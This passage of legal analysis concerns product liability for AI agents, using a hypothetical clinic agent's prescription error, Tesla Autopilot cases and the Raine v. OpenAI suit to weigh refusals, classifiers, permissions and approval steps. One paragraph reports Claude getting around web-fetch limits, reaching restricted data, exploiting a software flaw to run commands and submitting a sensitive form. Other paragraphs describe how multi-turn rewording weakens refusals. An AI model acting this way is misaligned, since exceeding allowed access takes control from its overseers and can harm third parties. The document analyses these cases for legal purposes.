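Other scholars conclude from the same problem of proof that commercial distributors of AI should be strictly liable and rely on insurance. Geistfeld argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that this theory biases the analysis toward strict liability. Geistfeld has separately proposed defining a defect by how the product performs. The proposal may carry some weight because Geistfeld is the reporter for the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI.

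Geistfeld reads the Restatement (Third) as defining a malfunction as a departure from what the maker manifestly intended. That works for an airbag, which the maker intends to open when certain physical triggers occur. An airbag that meets its specifications has not malfunctioned, even if a passenger is hurt. But an AI safeguard usually has a purpose like "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". Under this definition, every harm the safeguard fails to prevent departs from what the developer intended, so the developer is strictly liable for it. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" on safety measures.

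In the clinic example, a developer that adopted the check would prevent seven injuries and then owe $4.5 million for the other three, without any proof that it should have done better. A developer with no check would owe nothing until a patient proved a design claim. Geistfeld would solve this by asking whether the safeguard performed more dangerously than consumers would expect. Adequately warned consumers do not expect a safeguard to catch everything, so the three injuries would not automatically count as malfunctions.

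It is unclear how often courts would impose this tax. A judge could find that the developer intended a check that catches most prescription orders, and Twerski and Henderson already confine the inference of a defect to failures in a product's manifestly intended function. Geistfeld's solution also relies on a warning that the clinic received and the patient didn't. The solution is more attractive for ordinary malfunctions, which a Jotwell review of *Products Liability 2.0* describes as cases in which consumers have clear and settled expectations of how a product will perform. Most people probably expect office software to copy a number correctly.

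Herbosch sees less need for a new approach but would still prefer developers to be strictly liable for most harm their agents cause. There would be exceptions where a deployer made an informed and voluntary choice or where much of an agent's benefit goes to the wider public. Courts could move closer to that result by applying the alternative-design test more rigorously and considering the option of not using AI where people could do the job instead.

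That suggestion seems to conflict with the rule against judging whole categories of product, and it would fail as a proposal to abolish the office agent, for the same reason as the $60 million option. But it makes sense for a single task, and the check applies it that way by keeping AI out of refills while still allowing it for invoices. Herbosch's exception for informed deployers might matter more to the patient, because a clinic that knew the agent's limits and used it for refills anyway would probably bear the loss.

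The choice among these theories matters less when the patient can identify a missing feature, as the clinic's patient can. The developer could have added the check, which would have stopped most of these orders, and under any of the theories the patient would want to prove that adding it would have been cheap. If an agent instead made an inexplicable error despite good safeguards, and nobody could identify a missing feature, the patient would usually lose under the risk-utility test. The patient could still reach a jury under Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule, or under Geistfeld's if the agent had performed worse than its users had reason to expect.

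## Whether developers must build limits in or may rely on warnings

Even if the clinic's patient proves that a check on prescription orders was cheap and feasible, the developer can reply that it had told customers not to use the agent for clinical work. No general rule of American law requires a maker to enforce such a restriction through the product itself. But most courts won't accept a warning in place of a safer design that the maker could reasonably have adopted. Plaintiffs therefore have to argue for each built-in limit separately, within an ordinary design-defect claim.

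### Why a warning may not be enough

Under comment *j* to section 402A of the 1965 Restatement, a seller who gives a warning may assume that people will read and obey it, and a product that is safe when they do is not defective. Comment *l* to section 2 of the 1998 Restatement takes the opposite position. A maker that can reasonably design a risk out of a product must do so rather than leave a significant part of the risk to a warning. *Remove Child Before Washing*, an article on whether warnings can cure dangerous designs, calls the conflict between the two comments obvious.

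The drafters reasoned that a warning may not reach the people who use the product, and that those it does reach may be inattentive or see little reason to obey. In their example, a worker loses his balance while jumping onto the back step of a moving garbage truck, and the compactor severs his foot, despite large red signs on the truck warning him to keep his hands and feet away. A guard might have kept his foot out even after he slipped, which no sign could do. If no safer design is reasonable, an adequate warning is normally enough.

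The Texas Supreme Court had to choose between the two comments in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). Roberto Martinez was mounting a 16-inch tire on a 16.5-inch rim when the tire exploded. A label on the tire warned him never to do this and showed an exploding tire throwing a worker into the air. But Martinez had just taken a 16-inch tire off the same rim and assumed that the sizes matched.

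His lawyers argued that Goodrich should have used stronger wire in the bead, the part of the tire that grips the rim. They did not criticize the warning. A Goodrich expert testified that the existing bead might break at 60 pounds per square inch on the wrong rim, while the stronger one would hold until at least 130. A competitor had used the stronger design in similar tires since 1982. Goodrich said the stronger bead would only postpone the explosion until the tire was on the road, but its witnesses could not name anyone who had been hurt that way.

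Five of the nine judges upheld the finding that the tire was defective, observing that people often fail to follow basic warnings. Jurors could still weigh the warning along with everything else, and the majority thought the small number of reported accidents involving tires with this label might have persuaded many juries. The four dissenters would have ruled that the warning made the tire reasonably safe.

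The clinic's developer is worse off than Goodrich in one respect, because the patient never saw the terms of use, while Martinez had the warning label in front of him. The clinic also had a good reason to ignore the terms, since the agent was saving its staff hours of work.

European law is at least as strict. Under the preamble to the new product liability directive, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to first remove or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then control the risks that remain. They must also inform deployers.

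### Guards, optional devices and obvious dangers

In Bexiga v. Havir Manufacturing (1972), a teenager crushed his hand in a punch press sold without any safety device. The manufacturer argued that its customers normally installed their own. The New Jersey Supreme Court sent the case back for trial, reasoning that a manufacturer should not leave something so important to the haphazard conduct of the buyer. A developer that sells an agent without any approval step and expects each clinic to devise one takes a similar position.

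An obvious danger also doesn't necessarily protect the developer from liability. In Micallef v. Miehle (1976), a press operator knew that reaching into a running press was dangerous, but did it anyway to remove a speck from the plate. New York's highest court abandoned its rule that an obvious danger bars the claim. A developer can tell jurors that everybody knows AI makes mistakes, but in most states this would be only one factor for them to weigh.

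Manufacturers have won when a permanent guard would have made the product less useful. In Hagans v. Oliver Machinery (1978), a man hurt his hand on a table saw after someone had removed the blade guard. A federal appeals court applying Texas law ruled for the manufacturer because a permanent guard would have prevented the saw from making some ordinary cuts. The Texas Supreme Court followed this reasoning in Caterpillar v. Shears (1995), which concerned a loader with a removable frame to protect the driver. A fixed frame would have prevented the loader from working under low ceilings. The court also held that Caterpillar had no duty to warn about driving without the frame because the danger was obvious. Obviousness can therefore defeat a warning claim even in a state where it does not defeat a design claim.

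The most useful precedent for AI developers may be Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses (1999). A school bus company declined to buy an optional alarm that sounded when a bus reversed, partly because it would have disturbed the neighbors. A reversing bus later hit one of the company's drivers. New York's highest court ruled that the bus was not defective for lacking the alarm. A maker can sell a safety device as an option if the buyer knows the product well and knows the device is available, the product is reasonably safe without it in some normal uses, and the buyer is in a position to weigh the risks.

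Suppose the developer of the clinic's agent offers an approval step as a setting and leaves it off by default. An office that uses the agent for calendars doesn't need the step, and the clinic knows its work better than the developer does. But the clinic probably doesn't know how often the agent gets a digit wrong, so it can't weigh the risk well. A developer that published its error rates would have a much better argument under Scarangella.

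Sometimes a warning is still enough to defeat a design-defect claim. In *Genie Industries, Inc. v. Matak*, a Texas Supreme Court case, workers tried to move a lift while a man was at the top of its fully extended 40-foot mast. The lift tipped over and killed him. It carried warnings against this, the danger was obvious, and his family had no evidence of a similar accident with the many other lifts Genie had sold. The court set aside the jury's award. Phillips and Shoebotham (2015), in *Texas Supreme Court*, point out that juries ordinarily decide whether a product's risks outweigh its usefulness, but the court treated this as a question of law. Chief Justice Hecht, who had written the dissent in *Martinez*, wrote for the majority.

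A developer could rely on Genie if using its agent for refills were rare and plainly reckless. Genie would fit poorly if the developer's records showed thousands of clinics doing this every week with no sense that it was dangerous.

### Refusals and classifiers

An AI developer has no map of tasks to consult, so it needs something else to check.

The simplest limit is a trained refusal. The developer trains the model on examples of requests to decline, and the model can then decline requests with similar meanings, even if they share no words with the examples. This adds almost no computation when the model runs, but it is less reliable when a user rewords the request or approaches the subject gradually.

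Adam Raine's parents cite a measurement of this weakness in their original complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025). It comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, a document that describes a model's tests and risks. GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100 percent for handling requests for self-harm instructions when each test was a single prompt, but 73.5 percent when the tests had several rounds of conversation. The second set of tests may also have been harder in other ways, so length may not explain the whole drop, but the drop is large and people normally use chatbots in conversations.

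A classifier is a separate model that scores the main model's inputs or outputs for some kind of danger. The developer chooses the score at which the system intervenes. Lowering that threshold stops more harmful work but also more innocent work.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported both kinds of error in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a study of filters aimed mainly at information about chemical and other weapons. On 10,000 artificial attempts to get around the model's safeguards, the filters reduced the success rate from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7 percent more computation. A new version in January 2026 refused 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic.

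These rates are well below the one percent of tasks that the clinic's hypothetical check would wrongly stop. A prescription check would probably wrongly stop more tasks than Anthropic's filters did, because few office tasks resemble weapons research but many mention medicines. But it might miss less, because Anthropic was testing against people who were trying to fool the filters, and the clinic isn't disguising anything. An expert who relied on the miss rates from such attacks would underrate the check.

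A single accuracy figure can also mislead. The Raines' complaint quotes OpenAI as claiming that its moderation software can detect self-harm content with up to 99.8 percent accuracy. Suppose a classifier meant to stop prescription orders is right 99.8 percent of the time, both on orders and on everything else, and that 100,000 of 100 million tasks are prescription orders. It would stop 99,800 of the orders and miss 200. It would also stop 0.2 percent of the other 99.9 million tasks, or 199,800, so two-thirds of the tasks it stopped would not be prescription orders.

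Detection works as a limit only if it leads to some action. According to the complaint, OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50 percent confidence and 23 with more than 90 percent. OpenAI did not end any of the conversations. The software also allegedly gave a risk score of zero to an alarming photograph that he uploaded on the day he died. Plaintiffs will emphasize the flags and OpenAI will emphasize the score of zero, but the flags seem more important to a design claim because an intervention after any of them might have come in time.

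Classifying an agent's actions often works better than classifying the requests it receives. A developer's filter couldn't tell from "Finish the forms in this folder" that the forms are medical, but it could easily recognize a page with boxes for a drug, a dose and a prescriber's number. The filter would check each page just before the agent submits it, which would make every submission a little slower. It would miss an order the agent sent by email unless it checked emails too.

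### Restricted tools and permissions

A developer can also limit what the agent can access or do. It might block pharmacy websites and prescribing software, or let the agent fill in forms but not submit them. These limits are the closest equivalents of a geofence, because ordinary software can enforce them without having to interpret the task. They are also crude. A block on pharmacy websites would keep a clinic from using the agent to order bandages there, but it wouldn't stop a prescription refill sent through a general messaging service.

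Unlike a car, an agent may find its own way around built-in limits. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described four kinds of unintended behavior by Claude. Claude got around limits in the tool it used to fetch web pages, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

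Developers will cite these failures as evidence that technical limits on agents don't work. The objection is fair against an expert who assumes that a list of blocked sites would have prevented the injury. But the failures came from tests and internal use, and a collection of failures can't show how often a limit holds. The law also doesn't require a perfect alternative design. Even the stronger bead in Goodrich could have failed at a high enough pressure.

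*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. This technical limit is harder to get around than a filter inside the fetching tool. Some customers couldn't accept it, since an agent without web access can't book a flight. For the clinic, the comparable step would be to deny the agent's account the credentials needed to send prescriptions. The pharmacy's computers would then enforce the limit regardless of how the agent behaved.

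### Approval, identity and suspension

A human confirmation step makes the agent stop and show someone what it is about to do. It can be very effective against a wrong dose if the person looks. Staff who are asked for approval fifty times a day will soon approve everything, so the step works best when the developer reserves it for a few serious actions. Displaying the patient's last dose beside the new one would also make a tenfold error much easier to notice.

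An agent that decides when to ask for confirmation can also sometimes fail to ask. In its 2025 system card for Operator, OpenAI reported that the agent asked for confirmation about 92 percent of the time when it should have, across 20 categories of risky action. Software outside the model can avoid this weakness by holding every prescription order until someone approves it, although the software may fail to recognize an unusual order.

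Identity checks may cover a user's age, a professional license or the type of business that opened the account. They are relevant to Raine, where the user was 16, but much less so to the clinic. A rule that only licensed medical businesses could use the agent for refills would have let this clinic through, and the agent would have made the same mistake. Identity checks also exclude people without documents and require everyone else to hand over personal information.

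Suspension after repeated violations is harder to trigger by accident than a limit on single requests, because it depends on a pattern. In Raine, the flagged messages allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. But suspension comes only after several violations, any of which could have hurt someone. It might also be the wrong response to a suicidal teenager, who could lose a source of referrals to help. For a business, a mistaken suspension could stop payroll and scheduling along with the refills, so a developer would do better to suspend only the forbidden function.

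### Limits already in use

The Tesla plaintiffs could cite Super Cruise to prove that a road restriction was possible. There is no equally direct example for a general-purpose agent, but several partial ones exist.

In their complaint, the Raines allege that OpenAI enforced copyright more strictly than safety. According to the complaint, ChatGPT refuses requests for the full text of copyrighted books, and GPT-4o declined to make Adam an image of a public figure, but requests involving suicide triggered an instruction to "take extra care". The complaint concludes that OpenAI could have stopped dangerous conversations and chose not to. No court has tested this argument.

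If true, the allegation is good evidence that OpenAI could make its model refuse a category of request, but weaker evidence that refusing was the safer design. Someone who can't get a song lyric loses very little, while someone in a crisis may be worse off if the chatbot ends the conversation. The Raines would do better to compare the copyright refusals with a refusal to give technical details about suicide methods, which would not have required ChatGPT to stop talking to their son.

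Operator is a closer match in form because it could act on almost any website. OpenAI said it had trained Operator to decline some sensitive tasks, including banking transactions, and to ask before placing an order or sending an email. A patient's expert could argue that a developer able to train an agent to recognize a bank transfer could also train it to recognize a prescription.

The strictest example is a Utah pilot of AI-issued prescriptions. Nolla Health announced on 5 October 2026 that the state had authorized the pilot, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). Adults in the state can get creams and other topical acne treatments without an office visit. The system excludes oral drugs and severe acne. It can't write its own prescriptions and can only choose from preapproved treatment pathways, using facial images and structured clinical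 data, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

Human review loosens in stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out. The next stage covers 500 patients. The system issues their prescriptions on its own, and a physician reviews them daily. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the system's recommendations in real cases.

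The first stage is too small to detect rare errors. If physicians found no serious mistakes in 100 prescriptions, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. That rate may be tolerable for acne cream. The short list of treatments provides most of the protection, since even the worst choice on it is unlikely to do much damage.

The state also made the limits binding. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla may use the regulatory exemption only for services described in its approved proposal. Its terms of use may not disclaim or limit liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's authorized outputs. Anyone physically harmed may still seek remedies under laws the state has not waived.

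An earlier Utah pilot, run by the company Doctronic, is closer to the clinic's refills. It renews prescriptions from a list of nearly 200 common medications and excludes controlled substances, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary, says a physician had to check the first 250 renewals in each drug class, after which the company would sample about 10 percent.

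Many doctors considered these limits inadequate. In a letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately and complained that the state had gone ahead without consulting it. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The board worried that patients might stay on outdated treatment for months or years if nobody examined them. A list of approved drugs can't prevent that, because a drug on the list may no longer suit the patient. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objected that human review in such pilots becomes occasional after the first stage.

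The state has since tightened its procedure. New proposals go to outside clinical and technical reviewers, and companies can suggest safety benchmarks but can't set them alone, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can't waive federal requirements, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal clearance.

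The clinic's patient could cite Utah, but the office agent's developer would answer that Nolla and Doctronic built specialist products, and that an acne app, unlike an office agent, doesn't need to file invoices. This is a better answer than Tesla's was about Super Cruise, because an agent limited to a short list of permitted actions would no longer be general-purpose. But the patient's argument only requires limits on prescriptions. The developer could block them, or let the agent repeat the last approved dose and nothing else. The second option would have prevented the tenfold error while still saving the clinic time.

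### The argument for a duty to enforce

A general duty on developers to enforce the limits of an agent's intended domain would go further than comment *l*, because injured people would not each have to prove that a particular check was worth its cost.

The best argument for requiring built-in limits is that a developer can add a check once and protect the patients of every clinic that uses the agent. Most clinics can't inspect an agent, and a patient usually can't know that the clinic uses one. The developer also earns subscription fees from a use it has declared unsafe. If a written prohibition were enough, the developer could keep that revenue and leave the clinic and the patient with the risk.

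Voluntary action may also be slow. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida noted that federal crash investigators sent six carmakers their recommendation for limits on driver assistance, and that Tesla did not respond. Autopilot was still available on Card Sound Road two years later.

If the duty covered only the limits a developer had stated, the developer could avoid it by stating fewer. It would have to depend on dangers the developer knew or should have known about, whatever the terms said. The duty would then start to resemble the existing design claim, with the burden of proof moved to the developer as in California.

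### The argument against

Enforced limits would prevent some good uses along with the bad ones. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, defends AI prescribing as a way to reach people who would otherwise go without care. AI may also help a rural clinic that can't afford another employee reach such patients. A developer under a strict duty would have little reason to find out, because it would pay for the injuries it failed to prevent but not for the refills its filter delayed.

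Ausness argues that personal autonomy includes the right to take part in risky activities and to buy dangerous products. An adult who wants a chatbot's opinion about a rash, and understands that it may be wrong, can reasonably object if the developer makes the chatbot refuse. This is a serious argument against broad refusals in chatbots, but a much weaker one against limits on an agent whose actions affect other people.

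The surveillance objection is harder to answer. A map check needs only the car's position, but a check on meaning has to read the customer's work, which in a clinic includes patients' records. An automated classifier could read each order and discard it, so that no employee saw the text. But suspension requires a record of past violations, and a developer that keeps such records will have more to lose in a data breach. A check on actions that looks only at the type of form would reduce the intrusion but not remove it.

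Limits are harder to enforce on open-weight models. Once a customer has downloaded one, the developer can't see how the customer uses it, add a classifier or suspend an account. The developer can train the model to refuse tasks outside its intended domain, but others can retrain it to comply. A duty to enforce limits would either require very little of these developers or make it too risky for them to release their models.

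Under existing law, a plaintiff might argue that offering the model only as a hosted service was the reasonable alternative design. The developer would answer that a hosted service is a different kind of product, because customers download models to run and change them privately. Courts generally refuse to hold a whole category of product defective, so the developer probably has the stronger argument, but no American court seems to have decided the question. The developer's argument would be weaker if made by a company that downloaded the model, built an agent from it and hosted the agent itself, because that company could run every check described above.

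### Limits that depend on severity and power to act

A middle position is that limits should tighten as the possible harm grows and as the agent becomes more able to cause it without human involvement. This fits comment *l* fairly well, since a design that is reasonable for a dangerous action may not be reasonable for a harmless one. The clinic's tasks might divide as follows.

| What the agent does | If it makes a mistake | A proportionate limit |
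| --- | --- | --- |
| Summarizes a supply catalog | Somebody wastes a few minutes | A general warning |
| Sends an invoice | The clinic can correct it | A record of what the agent sent |
| Drafts a refill for a person to send | Serious, but the person may catch it | A specific warning, with the last dose beside the new one |
| Sends a refill to a pharmacy | A patient may be hurt before anyone notices | A block, or approval by a clinician for each order |

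This approach answers some of the objections. People could still ask a chatbot about medicine, and a developer concentrating on a few kinds of action would have to read less of the customer's work. It also explains why an agent that sends the refill needs a stronger limit than one that drafts it, even though both may write the same order.

A rule based mainly on power to act handles chatbots less well. ChatGPT could not send or buy anything for Adam Raine, so such a rule would have put it near the top of the table. His parents allege harm from several months of conversation with a vulnerable person. In such cases, severity would have to count by itself, and the developer would need limits that respond to what it has learned about the user, which again raises the concern about surveillance.

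Developers and juries may also disagree about which domain a task belongs to. An agent that books appointments can cause harm by postponing an urgent scan for three months, even though booking looks harmless. A developer can't foresee every such case, so a warning and some means of correcting mistakes may be all the law can reasonably require. Prescription refills are an easier case because the form lists the drug and dose before the agent submits it.

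## Causation, shared fault and damages

To hold the developer liable, the clinic's patient must prove both that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Usually this means showing that the injury would not have happened without the defect, which lawyers call cause in fact. The patient must also show proximate cause, which limits liability to harm closely enough connected to the defect and depends mostly on whether the harm was foreseeable.

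In Florida, a plaintiff must show that the defect was more likely than not a substantial factor in the injury. The court noted in *Riley v. Tesla, Inc.* (2022) that the judge must rule for the defendant if the probabilities are "at best evenly balanced".

### Whether McGee was the only cause

Tesla argued in Benavides that McGee's driving was the sole cause of the crash, and the plaintiffs' own experts made concessions that supported this argument. Moore accepted that drivers without Autopilot also run the stop sign on Card Sound Road, and that McGee could have been distracted by his phone and hit the Tahoe even if Autopilot had been unavailable. Moore and Cummings both agreed that confining Autopilot to its operational design domain (ODD) would not have stopped McGee from accelerating. Cummings said it would be "speculative" to claim that McGee would have left his phone alone without Autopilot.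 She also knew of no study showing that Tesla drivers reach for dropped objects more often than other drivers do.

Judge Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida still sent the question to the jury. She agreed that no design change could guarantee that McGee would have ignored his phone, but the plaintiffs did not need such a guarantee to get a trial. Under Florida law, an injury can have several proximate causes, and a defect need not be the main one. She found enough evidence that Autopilot's design had led drivers, and McGee in particular, to become complacent and rely on it too much. Letting drivers use it outside its ODD made this more likely. The experts said that McGee would probably have been paying more attention with a better design.

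McGee's carelessness did not break the chain of causation just because it came later. The plaintiffs argued that it would break the chain only if it was "highly unusual, extraordinary, or bizarre", and looking away from the road while driving is none of these.

Tesla (2025) made its strongest argument in its post-trial motion. McGee had driven through this intersection dozens of times and agreed that the car had stopped there only because he braked, so he had no reason to expect Autopilot to stop at the sign. But he might still have thought it safe to look down for a few seconds while the car steered itself, and misjudged how close he was to the intersection.

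In its brief supporting Tesla's appeal, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) cites decisions rejecting claims that a product had encouraged bad driving. In Meador v. Apple (2018), a federal appeals court refused to hold Apple liable for a crash that the plaintiffs blamed on distraction by an iPhone. The comparison is imperfect because Autopilot, unlike an iPhone, took over some of the driving. The plaintiffs suing Tesla said this was why the driver, McGee, stopped watching the road.

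### How a missing limit causes harm

A missing limit can cause an injury in two ways. The limit might have blocked the harmful act, or its absence might have led the user to trust the product too much and stop taking precautions.

The plaintiffs' road-restriction argument in Benavides depended heavily on the driver, McGee, having over-relied on Autosteer. A geofence would have blocked Autosteer, but McGee could still have sped and dropped his phone. The plaintiffs had to persuade the jury that he would have kept his eyes on the road if he had been steering himself.

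Blocking is much easier to prove in the clinic case, because the agent itself sent the harmful order, and the pharmacy would not have received it if a check had stopped it. The developer could argue that the clinic's staff would have typed the order instead and that people make mistakes too. That argument is weak for a single order, because even if the staff got one dose in 2,000 wrong, the chance of an error in this one would be only 0.05 percent. A better argument is that the clinic would have evaded the check or switched to a rival agent without one, but the developer would need evidence, for example that the clinic had evaded other limits.

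A proposed change can pass the risk-utility test and still fail on causation. In the earlier example, a clearer warning passed that test even though it would have prevented only one injury in ten. A one-in-ten chance that the warning would have prevented this patient's injury does not meet the more-likely-than-not standard for causation. The check on prescription actions would have prevented seven injuries in ten, which does meet it. If a copy of the patient's order survives, an expert can also run the check on it to see whether the check would have stopped that order, without relying on the average.

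To prove over-reliance, the patient would argue that the agent had accepted hundreds of refills without refusing or asking for approval, so the staff assumed it could handle them. The clinic's records might show that staff opened every order in the first month and almost none by the sixth. If they had never checked orders, the developer could argue that the agent had not changed their behavior. If they had caught earlier mistakes and kept using the agent, they knew it was unreliable, as McGee knew he had to brake.

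This argument is harder to prove than one based on blocking, but it helps rebut a developer's claim that the clinic was the sole cause. If the argument succeeds, the clinic's carelessness would be a result of the design rather than a separate event.

Suits over chatbot advice depend much more on over-reliance. Bowen Wan could have stopped taking her epilepsy drug even if ChatGPT had refused to write the plan her parents describe. Her parents would need to show that, without ChatGPT's advice, she probably would have kept taking it.

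### Fault and the injured person

Comparative fault divides responsibility for an injury by percentage. The Benavides jury set total compensatory damages at $129 million, with $70 million for Angulo and, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, $59 million for the pain and suffering of Benavides Leon's parents. Tesla's 33 percent share came to $42.57 million. The remaining $86.43 million was McGee's share, which Tesla did not owe.

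Tesla objected to both the percentage and the total. The jury had awarded $20 million more than the plaintiffs' lawyers requested in closing, and Tesla wanted the total cut to $69 million, partly because Angulo can still walk and drive. Bloom left the award intact.

If McGee had also been hurt, with $3 million in losses, and had sued Tesla, his 67 percent share of the fault would have reduced or barred his recovery. In a state with pure comparative fault, such as California, he would have received 33 percent, or $990,000. He would have received nothing in most states, which bar plaintiffs who bear more than half the fault (some also bar those who bear exactly half). Florida adopted a more-than-half bar in 2023, too late to affect a 2019 crash. A few states, such as Alabama, bar negligence claims by plaintiffs who were even slightly at fault.

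A bystander with the same $3 million in losses could collect at least $990,000 from Tesla in any of these states, because the bystander was not at fault. The clinic's patient is in the same position. Chatbot users such as Scott Winters face more risk, since in many states they could recover nothing if a jury put most of the blame on them.

A maker's share of fault can also be very small. In the Riley case, an 18-year-old died in a high-speed crash after Tesla had removed a speed limiter from the car at his request. The jury put 90 percent of the fault on him, 9 percent on his father and 1 percent on Tesla, which owed $105,000 of the $10.5 million in damages. The example favors developers because removing a safety limit is arguably worse than never adding one.

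### Who pays when the clinic can't

Suppose a jury puts the patient's damages at $1.5 million and holds the developer one-third responsible and the clinic two-thirds, but the clinic can pay only $300,000. The patient's recovery depends on whether the state imposes several liability, which limits each defendant to its own share, or joint liability, which lets the patient collect the full amount from either one.

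| | Several liability | Joint liability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most the patient can collect from the developer | $500,000 | $1.5 million |
| Patient's total recovery | $800,000 | $1.5 million |
| Developer's final cost, after recovering what it can from the clinic | $500,000 | $1.2 million |

If the clinic can't pay, the patient loses the clinic's share of the damages under several liability, whereas under joint liability the developer has to cover that share and pays more than twice its own.

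Florida generally uses several liability, which is why Tesla owed only a third of the compensation in Benavides. Texas generally imposes joint liability only on a defendant with more than half the fault. In California, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost earnings, but only severally liable for pain and suffering. If $600,000 of the patient's damages were economic, the developer could owe all of that plus a third of the other $900,000, or $900,000 in total. Under the European Union's new product liability directive, the developer would owe the full compensation, because a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim.

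The jury could also blame the pharmacy, which filled an order for ten times the right dose. If it assigned half the fault to the clinic and a quarter each to the pharmacy and the developer, the developer's several share would fall to $375,000.

Florida does not reduce damages for comparative fault when the wrong was intentional. This exception covers fraudulent concealment, according to *Order Denying 210 Motion for New Trial* (2019), a ruling in a smoker's suit against Philip Morris. A patient who proved that the developer had fraudulently hidden the agent's error rate might therefore seek the full $1.5 million, but would have the same trouble proving reliance as the Benavides plaintiffs had.

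### Punitive damages

Punitive damages punish the defendant and deter others, so the plaintiff has to prove much more than a defect. In Florida, the plaintiff must prove intentional misconduct or gross negligence by clear and convincing evidence. The Washington Legal Foundation sees a tension between punitive damages and strict liability, which requires no fault. The Benavides jury could have found Autopilot defective without deciding that Tesla had been careless.

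Judge Bloom allowed the claim for punitive damages because of evidence that federal investigators had warned Tesla of the danger and that the company could have fixed it. In her view, a jury could find that Tesla had recklessly disregarded human life to develop its product and maximize profit. Tesla's supporters respond that Autopilot met industry standards and that the driver was mostly to blame.

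An AI developer would have more trouble relying on industry standards, because few settled standards define what a general-purpose agent must refuse. Foreseeability alone would not justify punishment, so the patient's best evidence would be logs showing repeated dangerous orders, followed by a decision not to add an inexpensive check.

Tesla also says the trial was unfair on this point. Jurors heard at length about its handling of the crash data, which Bloom later ruled irrelevant to punitive damages. After the trial, Cummings, who had been a witness, said on a podcast that she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because Tesla had covered up data. She was guessing at the jury's reasoning, but her comment helps Tesla's argument for a new trial.

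The parties also disagree about how to calculate Florida's cap on punitive damages, which is generally three times the compensatory damages "awarded to each claimant". Tesla bases the cap on its own share of the compensatory damages, while the plaintiffs base it on the full amount. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) says that Bloom also used the full amount to judge whether the award was proportionate.

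| Compensatory damages used | Three times that amount | Ratio of the $200 million award to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tesla's share, $42.57 million | $127.71 million | 4.7 to 1 |
| The full amount, $129 million | $387 million | 1.6 to 1 |

If Tesla is right, the cap would reduce its total liability from about $243 million to $170 million. The statute has an exception for a defendant who knowingly acted dangerously and whose only motive was unreasonable financial gain, but the Washington Legal Foundation says the plaintiffs gave up that argument at a hearing. According to Electrek, Tesla also claims that a pretrial agreement set the same limit of three times compensatory damages.

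Tesla seems to have the better argument on the cap on punitive damages. In Coates v. R.J. Reynolds (2023), the Florida Supreme Court compared a $16 million punitive award with the $150,000 the tobacco company owed after the jury's 50 percent reduction, not with the original $300,000. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce gives the extreme example of a defendant 1 percent responsible for a $1 million injury, which under the plaintiffs' reading would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages. The plaintiffs can answer that Coates was about whether an award was proportionate, which is a separate rule from the cap.

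The U.S. Constitution separately limits punitive damages. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), the Supreme Court held that courts must consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the punitive award compares with the harm, and what civil penalties apply to similar conduct. The Court added that when compensatory damages are already large, an equal amount of punitive damages may be the most the Constitution allows. On Tesla's figures, a one-to-one ratio would reduce the total to about $85 million. Because the Court said "may", a higher ratio remains possible, particularly if the appeals court agrees that Tesla ignored a specific warning.

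### Reconstructing what the agent did

An agent's log can be as detailed as the car's in Benavides and still not show why the agent entered the wrong dose on a pharmacy's form. The clinic's record may have contained the wrong dose, the agent may have misread a correct record, or the form may have asked for a number of tablets where the agent entered milligrams. To tell which happened, an investigator would need the text the agent read, its instructions, every action it took and the exact version of the model.

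Even a complete log might not show why the model typed 50 instead of 5. Its output comes from calculations involving billions of numbers, and usually no single line of code is responsible. The investigator could ask the agent for an explanation, but the model would generate it afterwards, and it might not describe what happened.

Rerunning the order may help show whether the system was faulty. Many systems choose partly at random among likely outputs, so the same order could come out right the next time. If an expert ran it 1,000 times and the error appeared in 400 of them, that would be good evidence of a fault. One error, or none, would prove much less. The test requires the same version of the model, which the developer may have withdrawn.

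The log may not survive either, because the developer may delete its records after a few weeks or the clinic may have asked it to keep none to protect patient privacy. In federal court, a party must take reasonable steps to preserve electronic evidence once it expects a lawsuit. If it fails to do so and the lost evidence can't be replaced, a judge can tell jurors to presume that the evidence was unfavorable to that party, but only if the party intended to deprive the other side of it. Routine deletion before anyone knew about the injury would normally carry no penalty.

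The claim about the missing check avoids much of this trouble because nobody has to explain the extra zero. The patient only has to show that the agent sent the order and that the check would probably have stopped it. The pharmacy should have its own copy of the order.

### Inferring a defect from a malfunction

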